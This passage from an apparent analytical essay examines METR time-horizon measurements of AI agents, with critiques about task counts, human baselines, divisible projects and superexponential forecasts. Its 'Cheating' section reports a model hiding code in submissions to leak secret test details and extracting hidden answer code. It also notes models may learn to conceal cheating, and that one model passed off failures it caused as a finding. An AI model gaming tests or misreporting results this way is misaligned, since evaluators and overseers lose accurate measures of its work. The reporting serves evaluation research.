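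In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models more directly by giving them work that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task. Under a pass-or-fail rule like METR's, results like these would all count as failures, although the models had done much of what was asked.

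The failures often came from poor judgement. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic, despite having many examples of Epoch's style, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple one. In general, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

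*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two newer ones in its title. Again, none met the standard for an employee, although those two lead Epoch's capabilities index.

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task makes AI look worse than it is. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do well, the average score on the remaining ones can stay low while the share of staff work that AI can do rises. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may be meeting the easy requirements first.

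### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November 2026 update addressed the same weakness with tasks that resemble the less tidy parts of AI research. In one, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Neither task has an answer that a program can look up, so human judgement is the standard for both.

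People graded the arguments better than the models did. The results for evaluation design are harder to interpret. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now perform "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard for a design and not a test of whether METR would use it.

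These ratings can't show how fast the improvement is. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are points on an ordered scale with no unit, so we can't say whether the change corresponds to one doubling of a time horizon or five. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

There is good reason to expect slower progress on open-ended tasks, because reinforcement learning requires a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Whether a research direction was a good choice may be unclear or take months to find out. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in several measures of AI ability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that benchmarks overstate what AI can do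 in practice, told *MIT Technology Review* that the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks was no surprise.

### Few tasks, and training toward them

Another criticism is that METR has too few tasks, even if they are the right kind. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the time horizon of frontier models rose from about one hour to about four in 2025, when METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The essay argues that nobody should base conclusions about AGI timelines, research priorities or the race between the United States and China on so few tasks.

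As a rough calculation, if an agent has an even chance on each of 14 unrelated tasks, luck alone will typically move its score by about 13 percentage points in either direction. With a slope of 0.86, a 13-point rise from the middle of the curve almost doubles the estimated horizon. If METR used only those 14 tasks, it could easily mistake luck for four or more months of progress.

METR also fits its curve to the agent's results on shorter and longer tasks, which reduces this error. The objection is still serious for the growth during 2025, but much weaker for the long-run trend.

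Having too few tasks can also make the suite easier to target. The topics of METR's tasks are public, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that AI companies can train toward them. Even without copies of the tasks, a company could train a model heavily on similar problems in cybersecurity or machine learning, and the model's horizon could rise a good deal while its other abilities improved less. The company might do this without trying to influence the chart, since many of its customers pay for programming help.

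Gaming is hard to separate from ordinary progress when companies train models on problems like those in the test. A model trained to write software does get better at it, and a longer horizon on software tasks accurately reflects that improvement. But its ability at other work may not have improved as much. Private tasks help against memorised answers, but they can't remove this problem if they resemble the problems that companies train on.

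Other critics have argued that METR's method misses progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked for tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days, and TH2 has since begun to fill that gap. It also argued that much of the practical improvement during 2025 came from better scaffolds, namely Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rather than better models. METR usually runs models in its own scaffold. If the commercial scaffolds perform much better on its tasks, its measured horizons understate those of the agents people use.

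### Cheating

Reward hacking can also distort a horizon. METR considers a run cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids, and it usually counts such runs as failures. This worked tolerably well while cheating was rare, but it stopped working in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

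In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
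| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that the first figure would make GPT-5.6 Sol about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos Preview. The last figure would make its time horizon more than a working month longer than either of theirs.

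Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if we leave those tasks out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. How we score cheating matters most on the longest tasks, of which the suite has few.

None of the three ways of handling a cheating run shows whether the agent could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a success assumes that the agent could have, while counting it as a failure assumes that it couldn't, though it may simply have taken a shortcut. Leaving the run out avoids both assumptions, but for GPT-5.6 Sol this removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. As a result, the upper limit in the table is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

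METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also suspected that the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the scaffold affect how often models cheat. Clearer rules might therefore give a more usable result for the same model.

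Cheating that METR doesn't detect counts as success and makes the horizon too long. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and METR worries that later models may learn to hide their cheating rather than stop. A fall in the measured cheating rate could then mean either that models cheat less or that they hide it better, so a rise in the horizon that came with it might not reflect greater ability.

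## What a horizon means at and beyond human level

METR states time horizons in hours of human work, but its human contractors also failed more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay from early 2026, uses METR's success curve for the contractors to calculate a human 50% horizon of 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5.

People can have a time horizon of their own, even though their times set the scale, because METR bases task lengths only on successful attempts and counts failures in the human success rate. If one person finishes a task in three hours and two others fail, METR records the task as three hours long, with a human success rate of one in three. The contractors who failed gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours.

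The 98 minutes therefore depends partly on the test conditions. Someone who needs twelve hours for a task will fail it under an eight-hour limit. With more time and better pay, the human horizon would be longer, though perhaps still finite, because extra time doesn't always supply a missing skill or idea. One reader of the essay asked what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50% chance at year-long tasks, and whether that person would still fail the other half if given ten years.

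It isn't obvious which horizon would count as human level. The contractors' horizon of 98 minutes seems too low, because GPT-5 passed it in August 2025 but still did worse than the contractors on tasks longer than about four and a half hours. Requiring a 50% success rate at every length is too strict, since people don't achieve it either. If we extend the contractors' curve to a working month of 167 hours, their success rate falls to about 7%. (The essay gives 3%, apparently counting every hour of the month.) METR's one-month threshold marks roughly when a new employee becomes useful, which doesn't establish when AI and people are equally good.

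### Where the human and AI curves cross

The essay proposes dropping the fixed success rate and finding the longest tasks on which an AI still succeeds more often than people do. This is the length at which the two success curves cross. If we set METR's formula for the agent equal to the one for the contractors, the crossing point t* is given by

log t* = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

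where h_A and β_A are the agent's 50% horizon and slope, and h_H and β_H are the contractors'. For GPT-5, the result is about 4.5 hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, it is 440 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, it is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

That enormous value comes from dividing by the difference between two nearly equal slopes. Each doubling of task length cuts the contractors' odds of success by about 32% and Opus 4.5's by about 33%. On a one-minute task, the model's odds are about twice the contractors'. This lead shrinks by about 2% per doubling, so it takes nearly 39 doublings to disappear. If it shrank by 4% per doubling, it would disappear after half as many doublings, at a task length of about 15 months.

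The essay's author warns against taking the 444 billion literally and also tries a stronger human baseline, because METR considers its contractors poorly motivated on long tasks. Their curve gives a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. If well-paid experts managed 50%, a little over twice as good, Opus 4.5's crossing point would be 35.9 minutes. These are the success rates the curves imply:

| Human completion time | METR's contractors | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Hypothetical stronger experts |
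|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 63% | 75% | 77% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 39% | 53% | 62% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 167 hours (extrapolated) | 7% | 3% | 11% | 30% |

On 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5 is 11 points ahead of the contractors and 17 points behind the hypothetical experts. These differences are moderate, but switching from one comparison group to the other changes the crossing point by a factor of about 12 billion. It also changes which model looks better, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's crossing point against the hypothetical experts is 39.4 minutes, slightly longer than Opus 4.5's. The table's success rates are more useful than the crossing point for comparing models with people.

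The crossing point can also get longer because an AI gets worse at short tasks. Opus 4.5 was slightly less reliable on these than earlier models, which helped make its curve so flat. The slope in the essay implies an 80% horizon of 26 minutes for Opus 4.5, but METR later estimated about 42 minutes. If we steepen the curve to match the later figure and change nothing else, the crossing point falls from 444 billion minutes to roughly 150 hours.

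Over the period the essay covers, crossing points doubled every 1.9 months and 50% horizons every 6.8 months. The author fitted the crossing points with a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and projected that AI would beat the contractors at every task length by September 2026. Raising the human success rate on 16-hour tasks to 50% moved the date to December 2026, and raising it to 80% moved it to April 2027. These dates look much more stable than the crossing points, but the fitted curve assumes that such a date exists. Extending the trend in the slopes alone gave about 2029. The author concludes that accurate projections need better human baselines.

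### What makes a task long

A task may take a month because it has many ordinary parts, or because one part is very hard, like proving a difficult theorem. A competent person will usually finish the first kind eventually but may never finish the second. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that extending METR's curve to a month doesn't show which kind of task the month refers to.

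METR requires a task to be one coherent unit, which rules out the extreme case of a task that is long only because it has many ordinary parts. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words for a few hidden facts doesn't count as long either, because many people could share the work. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

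Without this rule, a tester could make a task as long as they liked by adding more problems. An agent that solves 99% of one-hour problems would almost always fail a "thousand-hour task" that required it to get a thousand of them right. It would need a 99.93% success rate on each problem to have an even chance of passing. But a thousand copies of the agent working in parallel could finish the set in the time one copy takes to solve a single problem, leaving about ten mistakes for someone to fix.

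### Whether agents could divide long projects

In a March 2026 post revising the 2026 forecast, Cotra suggested that the concept of a time horizon might start to break down once tasks take several weeks. A one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, is nearly impossible to divide among people because each step depends on all the previous ones. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide, but its parts still affect one another. A month-long project may go faster if different people build different parts, and projects that take years of labour nearly always have milestones and teams.

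If this holds for nearly all long work, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would spend their time dividing up the project, others would do the pieces, and all would keep records good enough that no agent had to understand the whole. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work but might work surprisingly well for a large class of software projects.

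The argument depends heavily on the word "consistently". A six-month project contains about a dozen 80-hour pieces. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each piece correctly, it has about one chance in 4,000 of getting them all right. At 95% per piece, that chance rises to 54%. But on METR's curve, with a slope of 0.86, an agent with a 95% horizon of 80 hours would have a 50% horizon of about 2,500 hours, and about a 70% chance of completing the whole project undivided. Dividing the work therefore helps only if the agents can find the failed pieces and redo them.

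Redoing a failed piece works well if the failure was bad luck, but GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If each of a dozen pieces had a one-in-three chance of being impossible for the agent, the chance that none were impossible would be less than 1%. A managing agent could try to divide the work differently to avoid the impossible pieces, if it could tell which they were. That is easiest when the project has a precise specification to check the work against, as Cotra's examples of a browser, a C compiler and a ported game did.

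Someone also has to divide the project. Cotra guesses that it might take two months to split a six-month project cleanly enough for people without the wider context to carry it out. That is about 330 working hours, roughly four times the 80 hours that were supposed to be enough. If planning always took a third as long as the project, a three-year project would need a year of planning, and no fixed horizon would be enough for projects of every size. Planning may also be divisible, with one agent making a rough plan and others working out the details, but a mistake in the rough plan could then spoil everything built on it.

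The last premise is that written records can replace an overview of the project. Human teams benefit a lot when everyone has a feel for the bigger picture, and Cotra doubts that their task-tracking systems capture it fully. The time needed to learn about a project is probably a minor problem, since METR's contractors needed only about an extra hour for small fixes in unfamiliar code. A more serious problem would be agents making choices that each worked alone but didn't fit together. But agents are cheaper and far more patient than people, so they could write and read much more documentation than any human team would tolerate.

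Cotra's argument is strongest for large software projects with clear specifications and good automatic tests, where agents might far exceed their measured horizons. For other projects, an 80-hour horizon at a 50% success rate is not a special threshold. Reaching an 80-hour horizon at a 95% success rate would take about six doublings from the 40-hour horizon of November 2026. At the most recent pace, that would happen around September 2028.

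### Measuring the time a team needs

Cotra mentions a colleague's proposal to measure a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. A thousand one-hour maths problems would then count as about an hour, because a thousand people could each take one. A bug that takes one person an hour to fix would still count as an hour. A web shop that takes one person a month to build might count as a week or two, if some people built the checkout while others built the stock system.

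METR's coherent-task rule either counts a task at its full length or excludes it. Measuring tasks in team time would instead give partly divisible work a shorter length. Because longer projects tend to be more divisible, it would also compress the top of the scale. Suppose a team needs 30 hours for a task that takes one person 40, and 250 hours for one that takes a person 1,000. The second task is 25 times as long as the first in individual time but only about eight times as long in team time. An agent advancing from the first to the second would make nearly five doublings on METR's scale and about three on the team-time scale.

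Team time would be hard to measure. It depends on the size of the team, how well its members know one another and how good the manager is, and beyond some point extra people slow the work down. Measuring it would also be expensive, since timing one two-week project with a team of ten would take 800 hours of labour, almost a third of the hours that went into all the timings for METR's original suite. Most team times would therefore be estimates, as most human times in TH2 already are.

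### Proofs, joint projects and tasks beyond human reach

Cotra's one candidate for a task that really takes a year is trying to prove a hard mathematical conjecture. The proof may be short once found, but finding it involves many failed attempts, each of which may suggest the next. This looks like the debugging example on a much larger scale.

Some searches may be easier to divide among agents than they look. If 1,000 agents each spent a month trying a different approach to a conjecture, they would put in about 80 years of round-the-clock work. That would help a lot if the approaches were independent, since only one has to succeed, but much less if the agents had to learn from each failure before choosing the next attempt.

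A mathematician working alone might need a year for either kind of search, so we can't infer from human completion time whether a group of agents would also need a long time. We also couldn't convert a single proof into a horizon, because one solved problem doesn't give a success rate.

Most work that takes people months requires collaboration, but Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, noted that all of the suite's tasks were self-contained and none involved a continuing exchange with a person. Feedback can change how hard a project is. With a weekly review by a good manager, a three-year project is closer to 150 one-week tasks, each starting with the earlier mistakes corrected. Without reviews, an agent that misunderstood the goal in the first month has to notice the mistake itself. The hours of labour could be the same in both cases, so human completion time alone doesn't distinguish them.

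Some projects also involve waiting, for example to see whether customers keep using a product. A faster agent can't shorten that wait, and a human completion time that counts only hours of work leaves it out.

METR's method can't assign a length to a task that no human can do, because it takes human times from successful attempts. Nor can anyone tell in advance whether people would need 50 more years to solve a problem or would never solve it. In METR's formula, the predicted success rate approaches zero as human completion time grows without limit, whatever the agent's horizon. If METR treated a task impossible for humans as infinitely long, the formula would therefore predict no chance of success even for an agent that had completed it. METR could instead leave the task out, but then the success wouldn't affect the agent's horizon.

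Tasks that people can't do could still help researchers compare AI systems. An item response model like Fithian's could rank them without human times, but its ability scores would have no equivalent in hours. A time horizon would still describe the longest work that people can finish, so it might leave out the AI's most important achievements.

### What a three-year horizon would mean

Three years of full-time work is about 6,000 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach that length around the start of 2029, but METR won't be able to measure them by timing people, as it did with the early ones. Having four people each attempt 16 three-year tasks would take about 384,000 hours of labour, roughly 150 times what the original timings took, and the results would arrive years after the models being tested. METR would have to estimate the human times or extend a curve fitted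 to shorter tasks. Kwa warns that METR's tasks don't come from a precisely defined population, so reasonable people could extend the trend in quite different ways.

Taken literally, a three-year horizon would mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing a coherent, self-contained technical task that would take a skilled newcomer three years alone. It wouldn't mean that the agent runs for three years, or that it can do every three-year task. Kwa asks whether it would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the person's job independently. Kwa says "there is no right answer" because METR's suite has no tasks that involve working with a person.

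There may also be few tasks that fit the literal definition. If most three-year projects are collections of shorter ones, a suite of true three-year tasks would consist mostly of unusual work, such as searching for difficult proofs. An agent could fail at these and still carry out large software projects by dividing them up. It could also succeed at them yet be a poor replacement for an employee, whose job depends on judgement and working with other people.

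## Whether horizons could grow without limit

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will become enormous but remain finite on any given date. Some forecasters instead expect each doubling to take less time than the last, which could make the horizon infinite within a few years. The two assumptions give similar horizons for the next year, but they can lead to dates for the automation of software engineering that are many years apart.

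### How a horizon can become infinite on a fixed date

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double. If H₀ is the horizon today and T is the doubling time, the horizon after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Some superexponential curves never reach infinity. If the exponent contains the square of time, as in H₀ × 2^(at + bt²), doublings keep getting faster but the horizon stays finite on every date. Hyperbolic growth, which follows a formula such as C/(t* − t)^k, reaches infinity at time t*.

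Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction d. The doublings take T, T(1 − d), T(1 − d)² and so on, and the first n of them take

T × (1 − (1 − d)^n)/d

As n grows, (1 − d)^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/d. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time. Solving for the horizon gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − dt/T)^(−k), where k = ln 2/ln(1/(1 − d))

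This is a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity at t* = T/d. The table compares it with exponential growth for a first doubling of 4 months, a d of 10% and a starting horizon of 16 hours:

| Doublings | Horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 hours | month 4 | month 4 |
| 5 | 512 hours | month 20 | month 16 |
| 10 | about 8 working years | month 40 | month 26 |
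| 20 | about 8,400 working years | month 80 | month 35 |
| infinitely many | infinite | never | month 40 |

For the first 16 months, the two horizons differ by less than a factor of two, which is about the usual error in a METR estimate. By month 40, one is eight working years and the other is infinite.

The date at which the horizon becomes infinite, T/d, depends only on the current doubling time and how fast that time shrinks. The starting horizon doesn't affect it, which is strange for a forecast. An agent that started at 16 nanoseconds instead of 16 hours would also reach an infinite horizon at month 40, if its first doubling took 4 months.

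### The argument for an infinite horizon

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes the best-known argument for such a curve. An AI that does at least as well as people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. The argument assumes that such an AI is possible and that someone will eventually build it. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so at some point horizons must outgrow any exponential. Kwa, writing for METR, calls this a good argument.

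The first premise depends on what "horizon" means, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, calling the point confusing. METR's 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, regardless of how often people do. METR's contractors had a horizon of 98 minutes, so an AI could beat them at every length and still have a finite horizon. An AI with twice their odds of success at every length, for example, would have a 50% horizon of a little under six hours. For that horizon to be infinite, the AI's success rate would have to stay above 50% however long the task, which is more than the argument assumes. The premise does hold if "horizon" means the length at which the human and AI success curves cross, but METR's chart doesn't show that length.

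Someone could also accept the premise but deny that it requires an infinite horizon. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that an AI is already superhuman if its horizon exceeds what one person could achieve in a lifetime. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is 11 doublings from the 40-hour horizon of November 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, plain exponential growth would reach that length in early 2030. Past that point, no single person could do the tasks, so no one could test whether an infinite horizon made a difference.

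Few people in this debate deny that an AI could be as good as people at tasks of every length. But we can't infer from this when horizons must start growing faster than exponentially. They could double at a steady pace until they reached several years, and only then speed up. They could also jump, if a new kind of system learned on the job as people do and the length of a task stopped mattering to it. An exponential would then fit well until the jump, with no gradual speed-up to warn of it.

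Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how a 50% horizon could become infinite even under METR's definition. An agent that notices and recovers from its mistakes can keep going on a task of any length. Redwood Research argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that, beyond some point, this ability makes each doubling of the horizon easier than the last, and that AI has already passed that point on software tasks whose results are easy to check.

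In a simple model, an agent's horizon grows without limit as the share of serious mistakes it recovers from approaches 100%. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake per ten hours of human work, recovers from 90% of these mistakes, and fails the task if it doesn't recover. Its 50% horizon is then about 69 hours. The horizon doubles to 139 hours at a 95% recovery rate, doubles again at 97.5%, and is infinite at 100%. If the recovery rate rises by one percentage point a month, the first doubling takes five months, the second takes two and a half, and the horizon becomes infinite at month ten.

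If developers instead halve the share of unrecovered mistakes every five months, the horizon doubles every five months indefinitely. So error recovery leads to an infinite horizon only if the last few percentage points of the recovery rate are about as easy to gain as the earlier ones. That is most plausible where a test exposes every mistake, as in the tasks Redwood Research describes. On other work, an agent may never detect its mistakes.

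### Whether longer tasks need fewer new skills

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the research behind the dates in *AI 2027*, give a separate argument for superexponential growth that doesn't depend on infinite horizons. They suggest that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may take less AI progress than going from one hour to two. Running a project for a month already requires planning, keeping records and recovering from setbacks, and a second month requires much the same skills, whereas someone who can only do one-hour tasks may have none of them.

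This argument is about how difficult each doubling is compared with the last. Seven and a half doublings separate an hour from a working month, so if each doubling needs 10% less progress than the one before, going from one working month to two takes 46% as much progress as going from one hour to two. The claim that doublings get easier seems safest for extremely long tasks, since a thousand-year project can hardly need many skills that a hundred-year project doesn't. It is much less obvious for tasks that take days or weeks, the range that agents are now passing through.

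Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that their impression comes from people and may not apply to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do. An AI that learns from examples may find long tasks especially hard, because the internet has far more tutorials for tasks that take an afternoon than records of year-long projects. A beginner can often get through a one-week job by following instructions, but a one-year job usually requires years of experience.

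The available measurements don't show doublings getting easier. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, difficulty rises steadily for tasks longer than 30 minutes, but their data end at 30 hours and the argument is mainly about longer tasks.

### What the forecasts assumed

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth in which each doubling takes longer than the last. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon would become infinite 45 months after March 2025, at the end of 2028.

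That assumption alone nearly determined the forecast. The two forecasters' median estimates of the horizon a superhuman coder would need differed eightyfold, with Jurkovic's at 1.5 months of work and Lifland's at ten years. Without the model's other adjustments, the exponential curve reaches the first after 45 months and the second after 73, a gap of 28 months. The superexponential curve reaches them after 29 and 37 months, a gap of only 8.

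A computational physicist who reviewed the model's equations and code in 2025 made this the focus of a long critique. A reader had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The physicist also objected that the forecasters had fixed the 10% without giving a reason or an uncertainty range. Another superexponential curve, with a squared term in the exponent, fitted METR's data equally well. When both were extended to 2030, the forecasters' type of curve reached an infinite horizon by then, while the alternative reached a few months.

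The forecasters corrected several mistakes and agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They defended including superexponential growth, arguing that leaving out an important possibility for lack of data would also distort a forecast. They found the critic's alternative curve less plausible than their own. In response to the nanosecond test, they said the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of such growth.

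Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025. The revised model gave superexponential growth a lower initial probability, which rose as horizons lengthened. This moved the median date five months later. Adding uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten changed the median by one month, and allowing for diminishing returns to research moved it 13 months later. All the revisions together moved Lifland's median for this model from August 2027 to February 2029.

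Progress so far falls between the two original curves. Twenty months after March 2025, the exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of about 5.5 hours and the superexponential one about 12 hours, again without the model's other adjustments. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is probably between 7 and 10 hours. Using a wider set of measures, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

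The AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* forecast in December 2025, predicts the time horizon from effective compute instead of the date. Effective compute is the computation used to train an AI system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Growth in the horizon can therefore slow if companies can't keep buying chips at the same rate, or speed up if AI accelerates research or if each further increase in the horizon takes less extra compute. The model's main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff.

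The last of these possibilities has a large effect on the result. Kwa notes that a single parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. It sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before, and there is little data to estimate it from. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, reported that replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one delayed the predicted arrival by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, however, even the exponential trend gave 2030. The shape of the curve matters less when horizons are growing quickly, because the curves have less time to separate.

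The same parameter can be applied to the figures for November 2026. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling of 3.6 months, with no other influences on growth:

| Change in each doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 | Reaches ten working years | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | about 320 hours | December 2030 | never |
| none | about 400 hours | summer 2029 | never |
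| 5% shorter | about 470 hours | early 2029 | late 2032 |
| 10% shorter | about 580 hours | autumn 2028 | late 2029 |

After a year, the highest and lowest horizons in these four cases differ by a factor of 1.8. A single measurement in November 2027 will probably not be precise enough to tell the cases apart.

The forecasters have since come to rely less on horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". The forecasters didn't know what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people strongly disagreed about how superexponential the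 trend should be. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers. All three methods gave similar dates, which is somewhat reassuring, though the same people chose the assumptions for each.

### What the data can show about the shape

In March 2025, METR fitted three curves to the time horizons of models released since 2019 and found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. This rules out a hyperbolic curve that had already bent sharply upward by then. But the longest horizon in that comparison was about an hour, and the arguments for superexponential growth are mostly about tasks that take weeks or months.

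The Bayesian reanalysis in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* used the newer TH1.1 data, up to GPT-5.2. Moss tried four ways for AI ability to grow over time. In the first, ability rises along a straight line, which makes the horizon grow exponentially. In the quadratic version ability accelerates, in the power-law version it can speed up or slow down, and in the saturating version it levels off. All four predicted the test results about equally well. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals in brackets, were very different:

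| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

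None of these curves reaches infinity at a finite date. Moss also tried one that does, but the data barely changed the estimated date from the one implied by Moss's starting assumptions. These results therefore provide no evidence about whether or when horizons will become infinite.

Kwa replied that the curved shapes would probably fit worse if Moss included the models from 2019 to 2023. Kwa guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but none matched a visible kink in the trend. Moss didn't test a line with one change of slope, which would have been the natural way to describe the kink.

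The November 2026 measurement doesn't settle the matter. Moss's dates imply that "one month" means all the hours in a month, or about 720. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach that horizon around February 2028. That date is close to the power-law forecast and just before the start of the straight-line interval, so it favours some acceleration. But an exponential with a slightly shorter doubling time than Moss estimated would give the same date.

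### Whether the recent speed-up is a bend

Doubling times fell from about seven months before 2024 to about three and a half in 2026. This could be the early part of a curve that keeps bending upward, or a single change from one steady rate to a faster one. Either would make a straight line fit the data since 2019 less well, and METR (2026) did find a slightly worse fit when it combined its older estimates with those from TH1.1.

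If growth is still faster than exponential, horizons should be doubling more quickly now than in 2024 and 2025. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours a year later. The horizon doubled every 3.2 months on average in the first period and every 3.9 months in the second. If each doubling since March 2024 had taken 10% less time than the one before, the most recent would have taken about two months.

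These figures come from different task suites and have wide error bars, but they are hard to reconcile with a bend that sharp. For a 10% curve to pass through the first and last points, Opus 4.5's horizon would have to be about 1 hour 40 minutes, just below the bottom of its 95% interval. A gentler bend, or one that starts at longer horizons, is still possible.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards a change of rate rather than superexponential growth. Other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, though the arguments for superexponential growth apply only to horizons. AI companies had also begun to scale up reinforcement learning in 2024, which would explain faster progress on both horizons and other benchmarks. Kokotajlo still considered it plausible that the speed-up was the "ominous uptick" that theory predicts a year or two before horizons become infinite. The comparison with other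 benchmarks is the stronger argument, because if horizons were getting easier to extend, they should speed up more than scores that don't depend on task length. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index also roughly doubled in speed in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

The 80% horizon shows less sign of a lasting speed-up. Between o3 in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it rose from 20 minutes to a little over an hour, doubling about every six months. The 50% horizon doubled about every 3.7 months over the same period. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* described the 80% trend as flat after GPT-4, steep while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and back at its earlier slope after o3. METR's curve-fitting may explain part of the difference, since a flatter success curve lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. But a real speed-up caused by better error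 recovery should lengthen the 80% horizon at least as much as the 50% one.

### Reasons growth could slow

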